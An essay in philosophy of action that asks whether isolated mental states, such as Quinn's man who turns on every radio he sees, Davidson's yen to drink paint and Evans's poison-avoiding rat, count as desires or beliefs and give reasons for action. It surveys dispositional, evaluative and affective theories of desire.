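# Must a mental state be integrated with an agent's wider psychology to give reasons for action?

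## Reasons, desires and the kinds of integration

A reason for action is a consideration that guides or justifies what someone does. Philosophers usually trace people's reasons to what they want and believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea and will typically make herself a cup. If she can't do so at once, she feels the urge to, finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea would be a good idea. She can also plan around this desire. If the milk has run out, she stops at the shop on her way home, and if a friend suggests coffee, she weighs that against tea.

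Suppose Nora walks into a sunlit kitchen and finds her hand reaching for the light switch. She does not want more light, was not thinking about the lamp, and can explain the movement only as habit. Something in her caused it and may cause it again tomorrow, but that something has almost no connection to the rest of what she thinks and wants. Followers of David Hume, as Michael Smith describes them in *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009), hold that a bodily movement is an action, rather than something that merely happens to the person, only if a desire and a belief cause it in a suitable way.

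The tea and the light switch are easy to tell apart, but other cases fall between them. In these, a state that connects with little else in someone's mind leads her to act flexibly and purposefully, or carries information that shapes what she does. Philosophers disagree about whether such an isolated state is a desire or belief, and whether it gives her any reason to act. They sometimes only appear to disagree, because "reason", "desire" and "isolated" each have more than one meaning.

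### Kinds of reason

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone acted, whether or not it was a good one. One consideration can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Helping the company motivates her but gives her, as minister, no normative reason. A normative reason can also fail to motivate. Derek Parfit imagines someone who fails to notice that a canal is frozen. The ice gives him a normative reason not to jump in, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know about it.

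A mere explanation of what someone did is different again. Habit explains why Nora's hand went to the switch, but she did not act in the light of any consideration about her habits. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, makes the same point about subliminal influences, which are among the causes of what people do. Psychologists have documented many of these influences, but nobody acts in the light of them.

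Many reasons are only *pro tanto*, meaning that they have some weight but stronger reasons can outweigh them. For example, one may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought to keep quiet, but the joke's being funny is still a reason to tell it.

This makes it hard to tell what someone means by "he has no reason to do that." Donald Davidson mentions a man who feels a yen to drink a can of paint. It is natural to say that he has no reason to drink it, and Jonathan Dancy holds that wanting to do something silly does not make it any less silly. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, reply that the yen does give him a reason, but that the prospect of being very sick easily outweighs it. On their view, people who say that he has no reason are conveying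 that he has none strong enough to act on. Both sides agree that he should not drink the paint. They disagree about whether the yen has a little weight or none, and the debate about isolated states is likewise about whether those states have any weight.

Whether someone has a reason can also depend on whose information counts. The standard example comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Williams thought it "just very odd" to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. It is more natural to say that he has no reason to drink it, although he thinks he does. Yet if he does drink it, his desire for gin and his belief that the bottle holds gin explain the act just as they would if the belief were true. Williams added that the man acts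 rationally relative to his false belief.

Later writers keep both halves of this verdict by distinguishing two kinds of normative reason. An agent's *subjective reasons* depend on her information and bear on what is rational for her, while her *objective reasons* depend on the facts and bear on what a fully informed advisor would recommend. So the drinker has a subjective reason to drink and a strong objective reason not to. Smithies and Weiss say that drinking is rational for him but inadvisable, if he has good grounds for thinking the bottle holds gin. His subjective reason is still a normative reason, and it differs from a motivating one because he would have it even if the telephone rang and he left the glass untouched.

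Some philosophers doubt that both kinds of reason bear on what a person ought to do. Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence causes a flash of lightning next door and badly burns a neighbour. Thomson held that this person ought not to flip the switch. "Perspectivists", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, answer that a fact can bear on what a person ought to do only if she knows it or it is at least within her reach. Recognising both kinds of reason removes the need to choose between these views. She ought to leave the switch alone relative to all the facts, but she may flip it relative to what she knows. Someone who asks for advice wants to know what the facts favour, while someone who blames another person or judges her rationality considers what she knew.

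### Acting on a desire and a belief

Much of the later work on acting for a reason starts from Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Davidson holds that someone acts for a reason when a *pro attitude* and a belief together cause the action in the right way. The pro attitude favours actions with a certain property, and the belief is that this action has that property. For example, Nora favours actions that will get her tea and believes that filling the kettle is one of them. Davidson's list of pro attitudes, which Esterhazy (2013) quotes in *Reasons for Action*, includes wantings, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions. Philosophers often call all pro attitudes "desires".

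The attitude and the belief must make sense of the action by showing what the agent saw in it, or "thought he saw", in Davidson's words, quoted in O'Brien's *Davidson on Justification and Rationalization*. They must also cause the action. Davidson argues for this second requirement on the grounds that people can have two reasons for an action and act on only one. Suppose a woman hoovers early in the morning, knowing that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may hoover only because of the time, even though either consideration would make sense of what she does. Something further must therefore distinguish the reason she acted on, and Davidson proposes that this is causation.

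Davidson called the pair of mental states the agent's "primary reason". Most philosophers now reserve the word "reason" for the consideration itself. When Othello decides to kill Desdemona, he thinks about what he supposes she has done, not about his own beliefs. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, although she is innocent and he has no normative reason to harm her.

On this usage, a desire can *give* a reason, by making some consideration count in favour of an action, but is not itself a reason. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go. On desire-based theories of reasons, it is a reason for him because he wants to dance. Defenders of value-based theories would look for something good about the dancing, such as his enjoyment of it.

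The most widely held account of desire is the *dispositional theory of desire*. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a particular way under certain conditions. On the simplest version of the theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This version is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. Defenders therefore add belief to the definition, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about.

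Robert Stalnaker's formula, which Smithies and Weiss quote, has the same purpose. Stalnaker says that someone desires a thing if she is disposed to act in ways that would generally secure it "in a world in which one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true". The last clause is needed for cases like the man with the petrol. His movements will in fact lead him to drink petrol, but if his beliefs were true they would get him gin, so the formula correctly identifies gin as what he desires.

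Michael Smith has developed the theory in the most detail. He takes a desire to be a set of dispositions, each of which depends on the person's other desires and her beliefs about means. Nora is disposed to fill the kettle if she thinks it works, to cross the road to the café if she thinks it doesn't, and to do neither if she would rather finish her letter. Smith also uses dispositions to distinguish desires from beliefs by their *direction of fit*. If Nora believes that there is tea in the cupboard and then sees that the cupboard is empty, her belief tends to disappear, to fit the world. But if she desires that there be tea in the cupboard, her desire tends to persist when she sees that there is none, and it disposes her to buy some, so that the world comes to fit the desire.

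The theory has well-known problem cases. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault. Because she is nervous, the belief itself may dispose her to serve that way. She is then disposed to do what she believes will make her double fault, though she does not want to double fault. Other theorists locate the essence of desire in a disposition to take pleasure in the thing desired, in its appearing good, in the way it holds one's attention, or in a form of learning from reward. Ordinary desires do little to settle this dispute, because in someone like Nora most of these responses occur together. Philosophers have found isolated states, real and imaginary, so useful because they can show some of these responses without the others.

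### Kinds of integration

On Smith's theory, a desire cannot be wholly isolated, since it has to combine with beliefs about means. Esterhazy objects that this kind of connection does not justify anyone's behaviour. A state can combine with others to produce a person's action and still be what Esterhazy calls "rationally isolated", because the person sees nothing good in the action. The objection depends on what kind of integration matters. *Integration* is the degree to which a state interacts with the agent's other states, and we can distinguish at least four kinds.

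| Kind of integration | What it consists in | An ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential integration | The state's readiness to combine with many other beliefs to yield new ones | Nora believes that the shop shuts at six, and concludes that she must leave by half past five and that her neighbour, who works there, will be home by seven |
| Deliberative integration | The state's entering into the agent's weighing of options, planning and choice of means | Nora weighs tea against coffee and plans a stop for milk |
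| Coherence with other attitudes | Support from the agent's other desires and values, and freedom from conflict with them | Nora likes a break in the afternoon and has nothing against tea |
| Conscious access | The agent's ability to become aware of the state's content and report it | Nora can say that she wants tea |

Deliberation, in the second row, exercises what *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes as the capacity to resolve "through reflection" the question of what to do.

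A desire can be consciously accessible without cohering with the agent's other attitudes. The man with the yen for paint has conscious access to his yen and could describe it to a doctor in detail. But nothing else he wants or values supports drinking paint, and his wish to stay well counts against it.

The reverse also happens. Smith points out that people sometimes act on a desire they are too ashamed to admit even to themselves, and remain unaware of it afterwards. For example, a man might choose his career, his city and his friends to win his father's approval, and sincerely deny it. He lacks conscious access to this desire, but it may fit well with his others, and it guides his choice of means for years. Williams cautions that some unconscious motives have only a symbolic relation to the actions they explain, so the action could not answer any question the person might ask herself about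 how to get what she wants. Such a motive lacks deliberative integration as well as conscious access, and on Williams's view it gives her no reason.

A state can also have one kind of integration only in part. Someone with an urge to check that the front door is locked may choose a means of doing so, such as stepping round a bicycle in the hall, without ever weighing whether the check is worth the trouble.

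### Three questions about an isolated state

Of any such state one can ask:

- Is it a desire or a belief at all?
- Does it give the agent a reason to act?
- Does it give a reason to someone who advises her or cares about her?

Some theories link the answers, but each link needs an argument. The man with the petrol wants gin, which gives him a subjective reason to drink what is in the bottle. A bystander who knows it is petrol has no reason to pour it for him and a strong reason to take it away. In Parfit's frozen canal case, an advisor who can see the ice has a reason to shout a warning, although nothing in the other man's information counts against jumping.

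People who care about someone may also have reasons for action that differ from hers. Schlosser observes that an obsessive desire can give a person a reason to seek professional help without giving her any reason to pursue what she is obsessed with. If so, her brother may have a reason to drive her to the clinic but none to help her get what she craves. So when a mental state gives other people a reason, it matters which action the reason supports.

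The step from "she desires it" to "she has a reason to do it" is the most disputed. Williams, whose theory of internal reasons ties a person's reasons to her own motivations, did not think that every desire gives her a reason. In his example, a man wants to drink what is in a bottle because he falsely believes it is gin. The desire may well move him to drink, but Williams thinks it gives him no reason to, because it depends on a false belief. Value-based theorists ask of any desire whether what it aims at is good in some way.

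Smithies and Weiss argue in the opposite direction, from reasons to desires. They hold that desires by their nature give reasons, at least when they are not based on some other desire or belief. It follows that if a state without such a basis gives a person no reason, it is not a desire, however reliably it moves her. Warren Quinn did not draw this conclusion about his own example, a man who turns on every radio he sees. He was sure that the man's state gave him no reason to turn on radios, but not at all sure whether it was a desire.

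## The man who turns on every radio he sees

In *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), Quinn imagines himself as this man. He supposes that he is in "a strange functional state", a state that philosophers identify by its causes and effects. Whenever he sees that a radio near him is off, he tries, other things being equal, to turn it on. This tendency is "all there is to the state". He doesn't turn radios on to hear music, news or anything else, or as a means to any other end.

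On the dispositional theory of desire, this man wants the radios on, because he is disposed to do what he believes will get them on. If desires give reasons, he therefore has a reason to turn them on. Quinn thought the man clearly had no such reason. He couldn't see how the state gave the man "even a prima facie reason", that is, a reason of any weight, even when turning on a radio had no downside. The state might help to explain why the man turned on a particular radio, but it "does not make the act sensible".

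Quinn is unsure whether the man's state is a desire. Perhaps it is a basic desire, one the man does not hold because of any further desire or belief, and some basic desires give no reasons. Or perhaps every basic desire gives a reason, and the man's state is not a desire. The example became influential, but philosophers who accept Quinn's verdict about reasons still disagree about which of these is right and about what the man is missing.

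### A reflex or an aim?

Quinn's few sentences about the man don't tell us enough about his psychology to settle what he is missing. In *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, Copp and Sobel (2002) imagine the simplest version of him. When he walks near a radio, his arm shoots out, his fingers close on the knob and his wrist twists clockwise, much as some people salivate when they pass a hot-dog stand. They agree that this man has no desire to turn on radios, since people are disposed to blink but don't normally desire to.

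Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, explains Joseph Raz's version of the same idea by comparing the man to a Coke machine. The machine is in a state that makes it dispense a can when someone inserts a dollar, but nobody thinks this state justifies dispensing the can. Similarly, if a man is in a state that makes him turn the knob whenever he sees a radio, his behaviour is the mental equivalent of a reflex.

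Smithies and Weiss describe a different man, who turns on radios intentionally. He will enter a room because he believes that there are radios inside, and he will stay out if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. So his beliefs guide his actions, and he leaves a radio off when something he cares about more is at stake. He has some deliberative integration, which the man with the twitching arm lacks entirely.

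We can easily agree that the twitch gives no reason without saying the same of a man who chooses his means and weighs the risks. His case is the real test of whether desires, as the dispositional theory understands them, give reasons.

### Seeing something good in it

Quinn's own answer is that the man doesn't think turning on radios leads to something good or away from something bad. Without that thought, Quinn argues, being "psychologically set up to head in a certain way" cannot justify going that way.

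T. M. Scanlon built this idea into a theory of desire in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). For Scanlon, a person has a desire in the "directed-attention" sense when her attention turns "insistently toward considerations that present themselves as counting in favor of" something. His example is a man who keeps looking at newspaper advertisements for computers. The features of the new models keep coming to mind and strike him as reasons to buy one. He need not believe they are good reasons, and may be quite sure his old computer is good enough. Chang compares this to a stick half under water, which still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

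Scanlon finds the radio man's urge bizarre because it "completely lacks this evaluative element". Yet he thinks that even with this element, the man's desire would not be a source of reasons. If a new computer would help its buyer, that help is the reason to buy it. If it wouldn't help, his longing for it gives him at most an indirect reason, since buying it would end the nagging. Likewise, a radio man with a directed-attention desire would have a reason only if something really counted in favor of having the radios on.

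The theory has trouble with anyone who wants things without having the concept of a reason. Copp and Sobel point out that a very young child can want its mother to pick it up and cuddle it long before it can think of cuddling as good or desirable. A pet cat has desires too. Chang adds the example of a child who wants mashed carrots. These are clear cases of desire, so seeing something as a reason cannot be essential to desire in general. According to Chang, Scanlon later accepted that his claim about ordinary desires might have been "overly broad".

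He could still hold that the thought of a reason is essential to adults' desires, but adults also have whims. In an example from Copp and Sobel, a woman taking a short cut through a rose garden stops to smell a rose and, when asked why, says she simply felt like it. Chang says that she sometimes wants to turn a cartwheel while walking down the pavement. The idea appeals to her, but she has no tendency to judge that there is any reason to do it. Scanlon allowed that what a person "feels like" doing might give her a minor reason, but insisted that such cases are "special, rather trivial". Copp and Sobel reply that if the wish to smell a rose can give a reason, so can the wish for coffee ice cream, which is an ordinary desire.

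Whims matter here because they are isolated too. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, observes that the more whimsical a wish is, the less it belongs to "the regular economy of our concerns", and the more tempting it is to deny that it is a real desire, a temptation he resists. One of his characters sincerely hopes that a friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet is true, although he has no interest in the planet's chemistry. His hope is serious because of the friendship, so it has some support from his other attitudes, whereas the wish to smell the rose has hardly any. If that wish is still a desire and gives the woman a small reason, then the radio man's trouble cannot be that his state does not cohere with his other attitudes.

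Copp and Sobel doubt that adding a thought of value would be enough to turn his state into a desire. Their man feels impelled to turn on radios, and he also keeps thinking how pleasant it would be if every radio nearby were on. Even when there is no radio in sight, the silence strikes him as a reason to turn one on. They think this sounds like a second symptom of his obsession. He might deny that he wants the radios on or believes that it would be pleasant, and he might go to a doctor, who might find a brain tumour.

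Their example is a stronger objection to treating a merely recurring thought as enough than it is to Scanlon's theory, if the "seeming" he has in mind already involves feeling. In *Attitude, Affect, and Authority*, Kalderon classes directed-attention desire as a kind of affect that makes reasons salient "in a phenomenologically vivid manner". On this reading, Scanlon's theory comes close to the view that what the radio man lacks is a feeling.

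### Feeling drawn to it

Smithies and Weiss defend that view. They define an affective experience as one that presents its object in a positive or negative light, where this is part of what it is like to have the experience. Hunger, for example, makes eating seem attractive, and fear makes a barking dog seem bad. The radio man has no such feelings about radios. He is not attracted by the prospect of turning one on or bothered by the prospect of leaving it off.

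Their argument that he therefore has no reason relies on what they call the *reflective access constraint*. Under this constraint, a person has a reason to do something only if it is "epistemically rational" for her to believe, on the basis of reflection, that she has a reason to do it. A belief is epistemically rational when her evidence supports it. The constraint covers only subjective reasons. The man with the gin bottle has an objective reason not to drink, even though he could not discover it by reflection.

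Suppose the radio man stops with his hand on the knob and asks himself why he is doing this. He doesn't feel like listening to anything, he doesn't enjoy turning knobs, and turning on the radio does no one any good. Smithies and Weiss hold that he can reasonably conclude only that he has no reason to turn it on, and the constraint then implies that he has none. His disposition to turn on radios does not give him a reason either. He can discover it only by observing his own behaviour, and even when he knows about it, the fact that he tends to do something does not count in favour of doing it.

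They also give other grounds for the constraint. Without it, they argue, someone could have good reasons for an action while rationally doubting that she had any. It could then be rational for her to act against her own judgement of what is rational. They think acting against that judgement is always at least somewhat irrational. The constraint also fits the common view that a person who reliably forms beliefs from unconscious vision has no reason for them unless she has evidence that she is reliable.

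One objection is that the constraint asks too much, since many people who have reasons could never articulate them. Smithies and Weiss answer that a person's evidence can support a conclusion she is unable to draw from it. Holmes and Watson have the same evidence that Moriarty is the murderer, although only Holmes can work it out. Another objection is that the constraint leads to an infinite regress, because anyone with a reason must also have a reason to believe that she has it, and so on. Smithies and Weiss accept the regress but think it is harmless. Someone with a reason to believe that it is raining also has a reason to believe that it is raining or snowing, and so on for endlessly many longer sentences, but she doesn't have to form all those beliefs.

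The constraint is weaker against a defender of desire-based reasons than it first seems. Smithies and Weiss also hold that it cannot be rational to believe a false theory of rationality. Suppose the defender's theory is true, and being disposed to pursue something does give a person a reason to pursue it. Then rationality doesn't prevent the radio man from believing this. The only remaining obstacle would be that he has to discover his disposition by watching himself. That is plausible for the man whose arm shoots out. It is much less plausible for a man who has spent breakfast working out how to reach the radio upstairs, since people usually know what they are planning without watching themselves. Against him, the argument depends on the claim that a mere disposition gives no reason to act, which the defender denies.

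Smithies and Weiss can support that claim by contrasting the man's case with one that involves feeling. If he felt attracted to turning on radios, he could know this by introspection. He could also see, by reflecting, that if the prospect attracts him, he has a reason to bring it about. He could then conclude that he has a reason. The feeling seems suited to this role because it presents turning on the radio in a positive light, and so favours turning it on over leaving it off. Merely picturing the radio on would favour neither. He need not be having the feeling at the time to have the reason. Someone who hates the taste of tomatoes has a reason to leave them off her plate even when she is deep in conversation at the salad bar, because she would feel revulsion if she thought about eating them.

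### From feelings to a theory of desire

Smithies and Weiss go on to draw a conclusion about the nature of desire:

1. All basic desires give reasons for action without needing the support of further reasons.
2. Only affective experiences, and dispositions to have them, can do that.
3. So all basic desires are affective experiences or dispositions to have them.

This is their *affective theory of desire*. It applies directly only to basic desires, and they explain other desires in terms of basic ones. For example, a woman may want cod liver oil without feeling drawn to it, because she is averse to the pain in her joints and believes the oil will relieve it.

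They support the first premise by appealing to the ordinary concept of desire. They adopt David Lewis's proposal that everyday mental terms get their meaning from the roles that everyday psychology gives to mental states. On their view, giving reasons is as much a part of desire's role as causing action is, and nothing that fails to give reasons "deserves the name 'desire'". They compare basic desires with perceptions, which give people reasons for their beliefs without resting on further reasons. They defend the second premise by elimination. The case of the radio man rules out mere dispositions to act. An experience without any positive or negative feeling, such as seeing that someone is suffering and feeling nothing about it, does not give a reason unless the person also has grounds for thinking that relieving suffering is good. Beliefs about value need grounds of their own. They call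 the conclusion provisional because there might be another candidate.

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, finds forms of this idea in Hobbes and in both James and John Stuart Mill, and defends a version on which desires are, very roughly, pleasant or unpleasant thoughts. On his version, a plumber cares about his children even while concentrating on a dripping tap, because he would be pleased if he fully imagined them being happy. Fehige also cites Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim, who hold that wanting something involves being disposed to feel joy at the unexpected news of it, and disappointment at the unexpected news that it isn't so. Quinn's man lacks both dispositions. He would feel no joy if he were told that a cleaner had left on every radio in the building, and no disappointment if he were told that a power cut had silenced them all.

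If feeling is what matters, a person should also be able to desire something without being moved to pursue it. Smithies and Weiss accept this and use the example of Lewis's madman, who feels pain as other people do but has no inclination to get rid of it. They imagine his motives reversed, so that he pursues what repels him and avoids what attracts him. They say he still has good reason to avoid pain, and still wants to, although he does the opposite. Milligan reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary cases. In one, a man hopes that his friend's theory about a distant planet's composition is correct. He cannot change what the planet is made of, and may have no disposition to act on his hope at all.

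Copp and Sobel would ask why the radio man goes round intentionally turning on radios if he has no desire to. Adults often say "I have no desire to do that" about urges they have but disown, as ex-smokers do, and Copp and Sobel suspect that the radio man's denial would mean only that he disowns his urge. Smithies and Weiss would answer that his behaviour comes from a "motivational state", a broader category that covers whatever combines with representations of the world to produce behaviour. They therefore grant that he has much of what their opponents call a desire. The two sides then disagree mainly about the word "desire", but whether he has a reason to turn on the radios remains in dispute.

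### The paint drinker and other rivals

Like the radio man, Davidson's man with a yen to drink a can of paint has a basic urge to do something pointless, and both men might act on their urges in the same purposeful way. A value-based theorist holds that neither man has a reason, because there is nothing good about drinking paint or turning on radios that nobody hears. Smithies and Weiss treat the two men differently because the yen is a feeling, in which the man is attracted to drinking the paint.

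They defend this by distinguishing subjective from objective reasons. A person can have a subjective reason to do something worthless if she has grounds for thinking it worthwhile, and they hold that feeling attracted to something is such a ground. That would explain why the yen gives a reason even if drinking paint has no value. They add that if the man had no reason to believe the paint would make him sick, or no reason to care, his yen might be strong enough to make drinking it rational.

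The explanation is less convincing when the drinker knows drinking the paint has no value for him. His feeling is then poor evidence of value, like the bent look of a stick he knows to be straight. Smithies and Weiss can say that the yen still has some weight because the attraction itself counts, but a value-based theorist has no reason to accept that.

They have another reply to Quinn's requirement of a thought of value. They argue that a belief about value is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a reason. It is not necessary because a hungry animal has a reason to look for food, and because people can have good reason to follow a feeling that conflicts with their beliefs, as Huckleberry Finn does when he helps Jim to escape. It is not sufficient because the radio man would still have no reason to turn on radios if he came to believe, without any grounds, that doing so is worthwhile.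 They agree with Quinn that a mere compulsion gives no reason, but they distinguish compulsion from attraction. Someone about to vomit, for example, may feel that it is inevitable without finding it at all appealing.

Michael Smith's diagnosis keeps more of the dispositional theory. In *Scanlon on Desire and the Explanation of Action*, Smith (2012) defends what he calls the standard story, in which every action has a desire, understood as a disposition, behind it. The radio man acts, so he has a desire. But people who are disposed to make things a certain way generally also like it when things are that way. The radio man doesn't, and Smith thinks he is missing this liking.

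Smithies and Weiss reply that liking a result is different from feeling drawn to it. A man may long for retirement and then find it boring, or dread a cocktail party and enjoy it. A firefighter may feel bound to rescue a child from a burning building without expecting to enjoy any of it, and she still has a reason to go in. They also apply the reflective access constraint. A person can tell by reflection what attracts her now but not what she would enjoy, so only the attraction can give her a subjective reason.

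Smith's diagnosis fits objective reasons better, though. A friend who knows that a man will be bored in retirement has good grounds to advise him to keep working, however attractive he finds the idea of leaving. Similarly, a fully informed advisor would want to know whether the radio man will enjoy having the radio on, and would care less about whether he felt drawn to it beforehand.

### Could it be a very weak reason?

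Perhaps nothing is missing and Quinn's verdict is wrong. Mark Schroeder, who defends a desire-based theory of reasons in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), argues that philosophers should not rely much on the judgement that someone has no reason to do something, because a very weak reason is easily mistaken for none. If Nora hears that a penny is lying on a pavement across town, she'll say that she has no reason to fetch it. But a penny is worth something, and she means only that it isn't worth the walk.

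This is a problem for anyone who accepts Quinn's verdict on the grounds that it seems obvious. Smithies and Weiss use the same point, citing Schroeder in support, to explain why people wrongly deny that the paint drinker has a reason. They therefore cannot treat the same denial as decisive in the case of the radio man. They recognize this and say they don't want to rest too much on intuition alone, which is why their argument depends so heavily on the reflective access constraint.

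Quinn tried to forestall the worry by including radios that the man would lose nothing by turning on. If he has no reason to leave a radio off, even a tiny reason to turn it on should be noticeable. But turning on a real radio always takes at least a few seconds that he could have spent on something else, so it is hard to be sure that we are imagining a case in which he loses nothing.

A choice between evenly matched options is a better test, because even a tiny reason should decide the choice. Raz remarks that if a pear and a banana are equally acceptable and someone wants the banana, it would be irrational for her to take the pear. Chang argues the same about two identical bales of hay. If someone feels like having the one on the left but takes the one on the right, we look for some explanation of what he did. Chang concludes that feeling like something can be a reason by itself.

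The radio man might face two doors that he has equal reason to use, except that there is a silent radio just inside the left one. His disposition would normally take him left, but a noise distracts him and he goes right. If his state gives him even a weak reason, he has made a small mistake. Those who share Quinn's view would say he has made no mistake, just as a man makes none when he fails to blink. This second verdict seems more natural, which counts against the suggestion that we have merely overlooked a weak reason. But a determined defender of desire-based reasons can still accept that the man made a mistake and say that it hardly matters.

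### Adding one thing at a time

The accounts are easier to compare if we start with a bare reflex and add to the man's psychology one step at a time. He is staying in a hotel where the lounge radio is off. At first, his arm shoots out as he passes it. Then his beliefs begin to guide him, so he walks to the lounge because the porter has mentioned a radio there, and ignores a radio he believes is a dummy. Next he makes trade-offs, and leaves the radio alone if turning it on would make him miss his train. After that he plans, and packs spare batteries. Then he resists obstacles, so when the porter locks the lounge, he protests and looks for the key. Later, the prospect of the radio being on begins to attract him. Finally, he comes to think that there is something good about it being on.

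| What we add | Who now grants a desire | Who now grants a reason |
|---|---|---|
| An arm that shoots out | Nobody | Nobody |
| Sensitivity to beliefs | Defenders of the dispositional theory, including Smith | Those among them who think that every desire gives a reason, perhaps a very weak one |
| Trade-offs with other aims | Nobody new | Nobody new |
| Planning | Copp and Sobel, tentatively | Nobody clearly |
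| Resistance to obstacles | Copp and Sobel, with more confidence | Perhaps Copp and Sobel |
| Attraction | Smithies and Weiss; Chang | Smithies and Weiss; Chang |
| A thought of value | Scanlon, if the thought is insistent | Quinn; Scanlon, if there really is something good about it |

Smith's missing ingredient does not appear, because a man can feel attracted to a result that he won't like. The man Smithies and Weiss discuss is already sensitive to beliefs and trade-offs, so their verdict can't depend on his behaviour being a mere reflex. Copp and Sobel say a desire requires a "thick enough" set of dispositions, but they don't say exactly how thick. Their list includes thinking about doing the thing, planning ways to do it and objecting when something gets in the way. They don't say whether a radio man with enough of these dispositions would have a reason, but they argue that non-cognitive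 desires can be original sources of reasons, so they could grant him one.

Schroeder's own theory of desire adds a requirement missing from the table. A desire disposes a person to be moved by considerations that strike her as salient, so facts about radios would have to catch the radio man's attention. Smithies and Weiss object that this is not enough, because the thought that there are radios upstairs might seize his attention and send him up the stairs without his feeling at all positive about going.

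The locked lounge example also covers two cases. The man might protest and hunt for the key while staying perfectly calm, in which case he has richer dispositions but still no feelings. Or it might bother him that the radio is off, and keep bothering him until someone turns it on. Smithies and Weiss count an aversion to a thing's absence as an affective experience, just like an attraction to its presence. So if his frustration is an aversion to the radio's being off, and doesn't stem from another desire, they should grant that he has both a desire and a reason even before he feels any attraction. Frustration is therefore a poor way to decide between their account and Copp and Sobel's unless the example specifies whether the man is calm or bothered.

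The additions also need not come in a fixed order. An infant who longs for its mother has the attraction with little or none of the planning. If feeling is what gives reasons, a state can give them while connected to very little else, provided that the person has conscious access to the feeling or could gain that access by thinking about the feeling's object. And a man might plan for years how to fill a city with playing radios, feel nothing for the project, and have no reason to carry out any of it. Deliberative integration would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for having a reason. Copp and Sobel's account gives it a larger role in determining whether the man has a desire, but they would need a further step to show that the desire gives him a reason.

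If the man is calm, the hotel porter has no evident reason to unlock the lounge for him. If the man is miserable, the porter has a reason to unlock it, since that would relieve his misery. But losing the urge would relieve him just as well. If the porter could rid him of it by talking to him for five minutes, the porter would have the same reason to do that and leave the radio off.

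## Rats that avoid poison and rats that press levers

The man who turns on radios can do so in different ways, but his state only ever leads him to one result. In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans considered whether a state with only one use could be a belief. His example was a rat that falls ill after eating a certain food and refuses it from then on. Evans thought that the rat has only a disposition to avoid the food, and that we speak loosely when we say, as is natural, that it believes the food is poisonous.

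### One belief, many projects

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the argument by comparing the rat with a person who believes that some substance is poisonous. If a woman believes this about a powder in her kitchen, how she acts depends on her other desires and beliefs.

| What she wants | What else she believes | What she does |
|---|---|---|
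| To stay well | Eating the powder is the only danger | Leaves it alone |
| To protect her family | Her children help themselves from the shelf | Locks it away |
| To harm an enemy | He will eat whatever she serves | Puts some in his food |
| To become immune | Small, slowly increasing doses build up resistance | Takes a little more each day |
| To escape an obligation | A moderate dose will make her too ill to go | Takes enough to be ill |

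Her belief about the powder is the same in every row, but she avoids the powder in some rows and eats it in others. In Evans's phrase, the belief is "at the service of" indefinitely many projects. The rat's state is not, because the only relevant desire we can credit the rat with is a desire to avoid distress. Its supposed belief can therefore lead it only to avoid the food.

Evans concludes that we can ascribe a belief only as part of a system of beliefs and desires. We can't replace the woman's belief with a description of her behaviour, because any such description holds only if she has certain other desires and beliefs, which we then have to ascribe too. For example, "she tends to avoid the powder" is false if she wants to become immune and so takes a little more each day. With the rat, we can say that the food made it ill and that it now tends to avoid the food, and we lose nothing by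 leaving out the word "believes".

Evans also held that beliefs help to produce other beliefs. When the woman learns that the powder is poisonous, she may conclude that she should throw away the spoon she used to stir it. So he expected a belief to have inferential as well as deliberative integration.

A state can carry complicated information without being a belief. Wright discusses pigeons that find their way home from unfamiliar places. A theorist might explain this by writing a program that takes in what the bird can sense and works out what it should fly towards. The program could be elaborate, but Wright thinks it would be "ludicrous" to suggest that pigeons know what is in it. As far as anyone can tell, the bird uses the information only to fly home.

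Wright describes what a rat would have to do before we would begin to have a use for beliefs and desires in explaining its behavior. It might keep its young away from the poison, carry some to the place where an aggressor feeds, and put some in an experimenter's tea.

### Knowing the plot of *Bleak House*

John Campbell objected in 1982 that some knowledge has few uses too. A woman may know the plot of Dickens's *Bleak House* and hardly ever have a use for it. If having few uses stops the rat's state from being a belief, then she doesn't seem to know the plot.

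Wright replies that what matters is whether her behaviour would change if her other beliefs and desires did. If she wanted to help a student, she would tell him who Esther Summerson's mother is. If she thought he was still reading the book, she would keep quiet, and if she wanted to embarrass him in class, she might tell him something false. Her knowledge is available for all of these actions, even if she never does any of them.

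The reply makes the test harder to apply, because we now have to ask what the rat would do if it wanted something else. Someone who thinks that beliefs are representations in the head could say that the rat does believe the food is poisonous but lacks a variety of desires. On this view, a rat with the same belief that wanted to harm another animal would use the poison to do so. Evans and Wright would answer that ascribing the belief explains nothing unless the rat's behaviour gives us grounds for ascribing other desires. This answer assumes that we should credit an animal with a belief only where doing so explains more than a simple disposition would. That is a reasonable rule for interpreting behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the rat has no belief.

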